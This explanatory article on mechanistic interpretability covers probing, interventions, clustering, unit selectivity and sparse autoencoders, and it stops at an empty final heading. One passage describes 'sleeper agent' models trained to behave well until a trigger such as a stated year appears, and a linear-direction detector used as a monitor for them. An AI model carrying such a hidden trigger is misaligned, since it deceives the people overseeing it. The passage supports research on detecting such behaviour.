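# What it means for a part of a neural network to perform a mechanism

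## What is claimed when a component is said to perform something

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work internally. Developers choose the procedure by which a network learns, but not the internal steps it ends up with, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits this work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The result is usually a short sentence with a part of the network as its subject, such as "this head moves the name" or "this feature detects dogs". Researchers do not always mean the same thing by such sentences.

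### The parts of a network, and interventions on them

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and usually passes them through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the numbers a layer produces, called its activations, depend on the input. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations.

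Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. Every layer then adds something to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can access the output of earlier ones only through it. A final set of weights turns the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

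The two kinds of unit that add to the residual stream are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads. An MLP is a block of neurons that works on each token's vector separately. A layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what it reads from their vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. Elhage and colleagues conclude that a head's basic action is to move information from one token to another. One set of the head's parameters determines which tokens it draws on, and a separate set determines what it takes from them and how it adds it back. "Read", "write" and "attend" are the field's usual words for these multiplications and additions.

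A component is any part of the network that a researcher makes a claim about: a neuron, an attention head, a layer's whole activation vector, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers turned to directions because properties that people can interpret often don't line up with single neurons. A feature is a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that someone proposes as a unit of analysis. It need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

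An intervention sets a component to a chosen value during a run while the rest of the network computes as usual. The value might be zero, an average over many inputs, or whatever the component produced on some other input. When the aim is to take away the component's normal value, the intervention is an ablation. Mueller and colleagues give the standard way to score the result, the indirect effect. For an input x, a component z with normal value z₁, a substitute value z₂ and some measure m of the output,

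indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. Neuroscientists can rarely do anything this clean. A network is a closed system in which every quantity is open to measurement and change, so, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, observe, hidden causes are not the obstacle. What is hard is finding a simpler description that is still true of all that arithmetic.

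### What researchers write about heads, neurons and features

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) has good examples of such sentences. It examines GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on a small grammatical task called indirect object identification. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The rule is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49 percent.

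Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. This need not conflict with the earlier figure, because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names with each other.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assign these steps to classes of heads. Duplicate Token Heads "identify" tokens that have already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads "remove" the repeated name from the attention of the later Name Mover Heads, which "copy the names they attend to". The full account covers 26 heads in seven classes.

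Other papers use equally varied verbs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts studies from the mid-2010s in which researchers looked through neurons by hand and found some "tracking" quotes, brackets or the length of a line. Work on image networks describes units that detect objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* sums up the Name Mover Heads as "responsible for getting the right answer". This differs from the original claim, because a head could be responsible for the right answer without copying anything, or could copy names faithfully without affecting the answer.

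No agreed definition settles which reading is correct. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that the mechanistic interpretability community "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description. They find that it relies instead on three working assumptions: that activations encode the state of internal variables, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms which people can at least partly understand. Two years earlier, Mueller and colleagues similarly complained that in the causality literature a mechanism is a chain from cause to effect, while interpretability researchers often use the word for any attempt to reverse-engineer a network and often leave the basic causal units undefined.

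### Four claims about a network that adds

The possible meanings are easier to distinguish in a much simpler network. Geiger and colleagues imagine one that receives three numbers, i, j and k, and returns their sum. Suppose it never makes a mistake. It might compute i+j first and then add k, compute j+k first and then add i, or add all three at once. All three procedures give the same answers, so checking the answers can't show which one the network uses.

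Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* works through the example with the inputs (1,3,5) and (4,5,6). The totals are 9 and 15, and the partial sums i+j are 4 and 9. (The first total and the second partial sum are both 9 by coincidence.) A researcher who writes that "L adds i and j", where L is a component of the network, may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means for L | What would be evidence for it |
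|---|---|---|
| i+j is decodable from L | L's activations contain enough information to work out i+j | A separate classifier that receives only L's activations returns 4 on (1,3,5), 9 on (4,5,6), and the right sum on inputs outside its training data |
| L affects the output | Some change to L changes the network's answer | The answer moves away from 9 on (1,3,5) when an experimenter sets L to another value |
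| L carries i+j | The rest of the network uses L's value as the sum of i and j | With (1,3,5) as input and L set to its value from (4,5,6), the answer is 14, that is 9+5 |
| L computes i+j | L's value comes from i and j by addition, and the addition happens at L | L follows the sum when i or j changes, the sum it carries stays put when k changes, and nothing that feeds L already holds the sum |

The 14 in the third row is informative because the network outputs it on neither input without intervention. Under the same swap, a component that carried k would change the answer to 10, and one that carried the whole total would change it to 15. All three components affect the output, so only the specific wrong answer distinguishes them. This is the idea behind the interchange intervention, which swaps a value from one input into the run on another.

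The four claims increase in strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. An experimenter can show that L affects the output without being able to decode anything from it. Carrying a variable requires both that L contain the information and that later layers respond to it as that information. Computing the variable is a stronger claim still, because a component may carry a sum that an earlier part of the network computed.

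### Different evidence for each step

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) find that researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association at the bottom, then intervention, then counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case had something been different). Researchers often have evidence of association but report it in the language of the upper two rungs. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can read refusal off a layer, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The same result does not justify calling the layer the refusal mechanism, or expecting the finding to hold up against new ways of getting around the model's refusals.

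In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go through the steps one at a time. They offer five principles and a preliminary one about measurement, and draw much of their support from neuroscience, where researchers made the same mistakes earlier.

Decoding can show that a system represents information without showing that the system uses it. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize what they see. More accurate decoding would not show which information is used. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers can test this by removing or changing the information and seeing whether later stages change as expected.

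If they do change, the component is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues insist that this still leaves its causal role open. In their example, suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but when experimenters destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Someone who had only the first result would probably have concluded that the region produces the song, when in fact the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. To establish a role, a researcher has to name the operation in advance and predict from it where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should hardly move. The 14 in the adding network is a prediction of this kind, unlike "some change in the answer."

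Hu and colleagues do not separate carrying a variable from computing it. Their next principle partly addresses the distinction, because it concerns how roles depend on one another. Their example is a region of the mouse brain, half in each hemisphere, that holds a planned movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both halves, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. So either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other through the connection between them, which an experiment on one half alone could not have shown. The equivalent test for "L computes i+j" is to intervene on both L and what feeds it, and to measure what happens in between.

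The two remaining principles concern the subject of the sentence more than its verb. The first is to treat the choice of subject as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode task variables from the population of neurons even after excluding every neuron that is individually selective, so a search for a single responsible neuron may be at the wrong scale. The second is to ask what stays the same across conditions. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. In that case, a claim about the algorithm would hold more widely than a claim about one head, which would be true of only one model at one point in training.

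An ablation by Wang and colleagues illustrates the preliminary principle that every inference depends on how the measurement was made. They replaced the output of heads with an average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name a head passed on, but preserves the fact that it passes on a name. A drop in performance is therefore evidence about the identity of the name, whereas replacing the output with zeros would test something broader.

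Hu and colleagues report no new experiment, and precedents from birds and mice show that these errors are possible but not how common they are in work on networks. However, at least one recent study of networks gives the same advice. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which stress-tests claims about attention heads, concludes that researchers should not assign a component a meaningful role without an interventional test matched to that role, even when the component matters to behavior, yields decodable information and responds reversibly to ablation.

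By these standards, the claim about Name Mover Heads is better supported than most, with three experiments supporting different parts of it. To find the heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three random names. Replacing the contributions of three heads caused a large drop in the right name's lead over the wrong one, which shows that these heads affect the output. Next they found that the more one of these heads attends to a name, the more it writes in the direction of that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This is suggestive, but it is only an association. The third experiment comes closest to testing whether the heads "copy" names. The team took the vector at each name's position early in the network, applied the head's own weights to it as though the head attended only to that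 position, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

The third test is set up as if the heads attended perfectly to one name, so it supports the claim that they pass on whichever name they attend to. It doesn't show how "Mary" comes to be that name, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the S-Inhibition Heads steering attention away from "John". The copying test therefore supports the claim that a head moves the name, which is about carrying, but not the claim that it works out which name is left, which is about computing.

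## Probe accuracy: information that is present but may not be used

Researchers usually show that a property is decodable from a component by training a probe. They run many inputs through a finished network, record the component's activations, and label each input with the property of interest, such as a word's part of speech. They then train a separate classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone, leaving the network's own weights as they are. In the simplest version, which Barez and colleagues set out, the prediction is

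ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the vector of activations, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a choice among the labels. This is a linear probe. An MLP probe adds one or more layers of nonlinear units, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.

The probe's accuracy on held-out examples estimates how often a classifier of that type, with that much training, can correctly predict the property from the network's activations on similar inputs. Probing does not change the network or measure what later layers do with the activations.

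### A unit that holds the sum and affects nothing

Geiger and colleagues show why this matters with a version of the adding network in which they chose every weight by hand. It receives i, j and k and has three internal units. Unit A holds i+j, unit B holds i+j+k, and unit C holds k. The output is

0 × A + 1 × B + 0 × C,

so the network always gives the right total. With the inputs (1,3,5) and replacement values from (4,5,6), it behaves as follows.

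| Run on (1,3,5) | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| A set to its value from (4,5,6) | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| B set to its value from (4,5,6) | 4 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

A probe can read i+j from unit A with perfect accuracy by returning A's value unchanged. The change to A leaves the output at 9, but it would have produced 14 if the network used A as the sum of i and j. No value of A can affect the output, because A's outgoing weight is zero.

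This network adds all three numbers at B, but a researcher who had only probe results could wrongly conclude that it adds i and j first and k afterwards. They would find i+j at A and k at C, which are the two values a network would need to add the numbers in that order.

The example proves that a probe can perfectly decode information from a unit that has no effect on the network's output. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the example doesn't show how often training produces units like A.

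### From "decodable" to "performs"

To get from a probe's score to the claim that a component L performs the operation that yields some property Z, a researcher needs all of the following:

1. A probe predicts Z from L's activations with high accuracy.
2. The accuracy reflects what is in the activations, and the probe did not simply learn the task during its own training.
3. The probe is picking up Z itself and not something that tends to accompany Z in the data.
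4. L carries Z, so later layers use its value as Z.
5. L also computes Z.

The score establishes only the first of these. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task from scratch. It can also rely on a correlate. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns might partly detect rare words. Unit A shows that later layers may not use the value, and a probe on L alone can't distinguish whether L computes the value or only carries it. Philosophers make a similar distinction, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats carrying information as only one of four conditions that together suffice for representing something.

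### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To measure how much of a score might come from the probe, they invented control tasks. Their main experiment used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels. A probe can only do well by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

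selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units predicted 97.3 percent of the real part-of-speech tags and 92.8 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe predicted 97.2 percent of the real tags but only 71.2 percent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. Cutting the MLP probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word in a sentence depends on, the 1,000-unit probe was slightly more accurate on the control (93.0 percent) than on the real task (92.3 percent).

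Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from easier access to the identity of each word. Probes reached 96.3 percent accuracy even on an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors, so raw accuracy differs little between a trained layer and a random one.

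Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, which makes the task unlike real language and leaves memorization as the best strategy. Geiger and colleagues found that selectivity also depends on how much there is to memorize. They probed a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Small classes of words such as "every" and "no" had so few combinations to learn that selectivity was close to zero, while long phrases had so many that control accuracy fell to about chance. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

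An alternative to accuracy is to measure how difficult it is to extract the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does this by counting the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) reports a comparison in which accuracy was 97.5 percent on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control, but the description length was more than five times as large for the control, at 470 kilobits compared with 85.

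Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

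### Properties that the task does not need

Even a selective probe may detect information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs were all in the past tense. Distinguishing past from present does not help a network trained only on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets of networks for tense.

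The results were nearly identical. For one typical design, the probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy when tense had never varied in training and 82.9 percent when it had. Guessing would give 50 percent. The same design gave 78.8 and 79.5 percent for whether the subject is singular or plural, and 75.5 and 76.1 percent for the object. The filter's tense labels agreed with the original ones only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got past it. But a few such sentences could hardly explain why the results were so close.

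Much of the information came from outside the task. The networks started with word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started them from random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense in the same design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. A probe on a modern language model could have the same problem, because the model may have learned a property for some other task in its training data.

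Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and took the property out. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new linear probe could do no better than guess the commonest label. For a two-valued property with probe direction w, each deletion is

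h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

They then checked how often BERT's final layer still predicted the right word, and compared this with the result of deleting the same number of random directions. In the version below, BERT could see the words it was predicting and got about 94 percent right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Words right, random deletion | Words right, property deleted |
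|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Coarse part of speech and phrase boundaries show the clearest contrast. Probes could read both with accuracy well above chance. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than deleting random directions did, while deleting phrase-boundary information did not lower it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have dealt with phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict words it could not see, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy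 by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use this information slightly in that task.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to the task. This is weak evidence because they tested only six properties. The dependency row adds little, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors ruins its predictions.

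### Why it is hard to remove one property

An experimenter who deletes a property from a network's representations wants to remove all of it and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the first aim completeness and the second selectivity (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to mean something different). It compared the leading methods and found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in all of them.

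A word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so deleting every direction that helps predict the role also deletes some information about position. Deleting fewer directions would preserve the information about position but leave some about the role. A linear method may also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Stronger interventions can remove it, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may do more "collateral damage" to everything else.

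This makes both outcomes of a deletion experiment ambiguous. If performance drops, the cause may be the collateral damage. If it doesn't, the deletion may have been incomplete, or, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the answer. Elazar and colleagues tried to rule out collateral damage by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last stage. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent for coarse part of speech but only 73.8 percent for dependency labels, so deleting the dependency information had evidently removed more than they intended. They concede that even a full recovery would not prove that the deletion removed nothing else.

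The 2024 comparison found that interventions that change a property to a different value, such as singular to plural, tend to be more complete and reliable than those that remove it, even when the two methods are otherwise almost the same. The most reliable interventions also had the most consistent effects on what the model did. Changing a property to a known value also allows a specific prediction, like the 14 in the adding network.

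### What the input already gives away

Some of the uncertainty about a probe's score can be settled without touching the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes comparing each score with two reference points. The floor is the best score available from some simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best available from the whole input. If T is the property, O the simple description and I the full input, then

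floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T) and ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Both are on the scale of R², the share of variation in T that a prediction accounts for. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and reports what fraction of it a probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg first tried this on small transformers that estimate an effect from several noisy studies, where both reference points can be calculated exactly. When the test data became noisier, the probe's R² for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data had become less informative. The fraction of headroom recovered went from 78 to 82 percent, so the network was extracting about the same share of the available information as before.

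Garg then re-examined some well-known probes of language models, and the results varied widely. Researchers had reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that sees only short strings of text from the conversation gets 0.92 to 0.98, so these scores show almost nothing about the model. The evidence for a representation of truth is stronger. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers reached 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation, while a text classifier with the same training was at chance. Probes for the location of places around the world also did well, recovering 63 to 77 percent of the headroom, but within New York City they scored no better than the floor.

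These fractions are approximate, because Garg had to assume a ceiling of 1 for most of the published probes, and a different simple description would give a different floor. Even a high fraction would not show that the network uses the property, as Garg acknowledges. For example, unit A in the adding network holds i+j exactly but has an outgoing weight of zero, which could not be detected from any floor or ceiling.

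### What probes can still support

A probe's failure is some evidence that the information is missing. Elazar and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance. Barez and colleagues are more careful, and list low accuracy among the results that don't show the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple. A probe may also test for the wrong thing.

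One example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other color, so a list of who placed which disc does not give the current position. A predictor that uses only who placed each disc gets 80 percent of the squares right, and Garg notes that a linear probe for "black, white or empty" does worse, at 74 percent. But when other researchers changed the labels to "mine, theirs or empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe got 99 percent. From the first probe alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the network keeps no record of the flips.

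For some purposes, a probe only needs to predict accurately. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2024. The detector is a single direction, the difference between average activations on pairs of prompts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 0.99 out of 1, even though building it required no examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. Someone using it as a monitor needs to know whether it will work on new cases and whether it outperforms a classifier that reads the text, but not whether the model uses that direction.

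Success on one prediction does not guarantee success on a closely related one. In Truong's study, fifteen measurements of a network during training helped predict how its response to a brief change in the training settings would compare with its response at other points in the same run. The measurements also seemed to be 16.1 percent better than ordinary measures at finding a point in a different run that would respond similarly, but 30 percent of placebo trials did at least as well.

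Probes can also point experimenters to the right place. In the sentence-judging network, Geiger and colleagues found that probes and interventions showed broadly similar trends for nouns, verbs and other content words, and for whole phrases. In the better-known case of Othello-GPT, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes (unlike the one at 74 percent) identified the state of each square with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein then raise the worry that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and that the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from those moves.

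To test whether the network uses the board state, one can edit the activations so that the probe reads a black square as white, then run the rest of the network and check whether its predicted moves change to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that altering the activations does change the model's outputs, and take this as evidence that the network uses the board state. The experiment required the probe to identify which activations to edit and what each edit should mean. But a probe could have had the same 1.7 percent error rate on a network that stored only the moves.

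## Activation clusters, selective units and learned features

A probe can only find a property that the researcher has already thought of and labelled. Researchers can also look for structure in the activations first and then ask what it corresponds to. They may group inputs that produce similar activations, search for units that fire mainly for one category, or train a second network to break the activations into a large set of features. A person or a language model then examines the inputs that belong to each group or activate each unit or feature, and chooses a name such as "dogs" or "Albert Einstein".

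What they have at that point is a grouping of inputs, which depends on several choices.

| Method | What it establishes | Choices that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | These inputs produce similar activations | The layer, the scale of each unit, the distance measure, the number of groups, the inputs |
| Unit selectivity | This unit is more active on average for one category than for the others | Which directions count as units, the selectivity measure, the categories, the inputs |
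| Sparse autoencoder with labels | A few of these directions at a time roughly rebuild the activations, and a label predicts where one of them fires | The number of features, the weight on sparsity, the training text, the labelling method |

Like probes, these methods leave open whether the network uses what they find.

### A grouping can change when the computation does not

To cluster activations, a researcher treats each input's activations as a point in space and groups points that are close together. The hand-built adding network shows how much the clusters depend on the definition of "close". Its unit A holds i+j, B holds the total and C holds k, but only B affects the output.

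| Input | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3,5) | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| (4,5,6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| (0,4,11) | 4 | 15 | 11 | 15 |

The straight-line distance from the activations for (0,4,11) is 7.1 to those for (4,5,6) and 8.5 to those for (1,3,5), so clustering would pair the two inputs that add up to 15. Multiplying the weights going into A by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it raises the first distance to 50.2 while the second stays at 8.5. Clustering would then pair the two inputs for which i+j is 4.

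Rescaling all the units to have equal variance would fix this problem, but a unit that has no effect on the answer would then count as much as the one that determines it.

### Simple properties can dominate the variance

Training can also produce a large imbalance between properties. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small MLPs to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was a 1, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. The remaining 27 entries were noise. The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new lists.

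The researchers looked at the last layer before the output, where both answers are a single linear step away. They measured how much of the variation in that layer each property accounts for. This reverses the direction of a probe, because it predicts the activations from the property:

share of variance = 1 − E‖Wf(x) − h(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the property's value for input x, h(x) is the activation vector with the average subtracted, and W holds the best-fitting weights. In a later paper on the same experiments, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the share at over 50 percent for the easy property and around 5 percent for the hard one.

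A common way to look for clusters is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. On a plot of the top two directions, the activations formed two clusters that matched the answer to the easy question, with almost no trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues discarded everything except those two directions, the network still answered the easy question perfectly. It did no better than chance on the hard question until they kept at least four directions. Someone with only the plot might therefore wrongly conclude that the network does something very simple.

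They also checked that the network uses both properties. For each property, they took the difference between the activations predicted when it is present and when it is absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Moving along the easy direction flipped every easy answer and no hard ones. Moving along the hard direction flipped every hard answer and, unless the change was extremely large, no easy ones. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change, so the property with less variance was easier to manipulate.

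Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Training the networks on the hard property first narrowed the gap, but the easy property still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, which leave different intermediate values in the activations. For instance, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard property first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs.

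These tasks were artificial and designed so that both properties mattered equally. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of a more realistic image classifier in which simpler features tended to matter more to its decisions, although complex ones still contributed. The bias also reversed in one of their own experiments, where a common type of image network represented shape more strongly than color, even though color was easier to learn. So variance may sometimes indicate importance, but researchers can't assume it does.

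The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Networks trained only on hard properties could look more like networks trained on easy ones than like others trained on the same hard properties. An extreme case in the 2025 paper is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted. A system that worked like this could compute something reliably with no obvious sign of it in its activations.

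### Units that respond to one category

Single units also show this kind of imbalance. In the experiments above, even the units that responded most to the hard property usually carried a stronger signal about the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers might group these units with those that carry a signal only about the easy property, or discard them because they respond to both.

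Researchers often describe a unit by the category that activates it most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average across the other classes. A unit that averages 8 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.6, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

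They wanted to know whether selective units matter more to the network. They tested three image classifiers: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer one for the much larger ImageNet collection. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much worse the classifier did. (In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which is one detector applied across the entire image.)

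For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage, but almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. An alternative measure, which also counts information about several classes, gave similar results. However, Morcos and colleagues looked only at selectivity for whole classes, and they say their findings may not apply to units selective for something narrower.

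Later studies disagreed about what this means. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), other researchers got the same result when they removed one unit at a time, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity does help. Redundant units may have masked the effect of single removals. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, according to the paper, because it disables a unit only after the network has trained with it.

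Leavitt and Morcos therefore tried discouraging selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. In a follow-up study, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruption of their inputs. Selective units may still be useful, but the selectivity index is a poor guide to which units the network depends on. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that reached the same conclusion.

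### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead of single units. It is a separate network that learns to copy another network's activations through a wide middle layer, with only a few units of that layer active at a time. For an activation vector h, it computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ keeps the values in f from going below zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

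‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) is a penalty for having too much active at once and λ sets its weight. Each entry of f belongs to one learned feature. The entry gives the strength with which the feature fires, and the matching column of W_dec gives its direction in the original network's activations.

This objective does not depend on what the original network does next. The first term rewards accurate copying. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this favors high-variance properties and may neglect others that the network needs.

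The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An autoencoder could learn six features, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. It could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only the "blue square" feature. The penalty favors the nine-feature version because fewer features are active at a time, but its "blue square" feature would be misleading if the network handles color and shape separately.

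An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually automate the labelling. They collect passages on which a feature fires, prompt a language model to describe what the passages have in common, and test whether a model can use the description to predict where the feature fires in other text. Joshi and colleagues say that accurate predictions show that the description distinguishes contexts where the feature fires from those where it doesn't, but do not confirm the feature's causal role. They cite a precedent in topic modeling, where people have given meaningful names to arbitrary clusters of words.

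### Good labels for random networks

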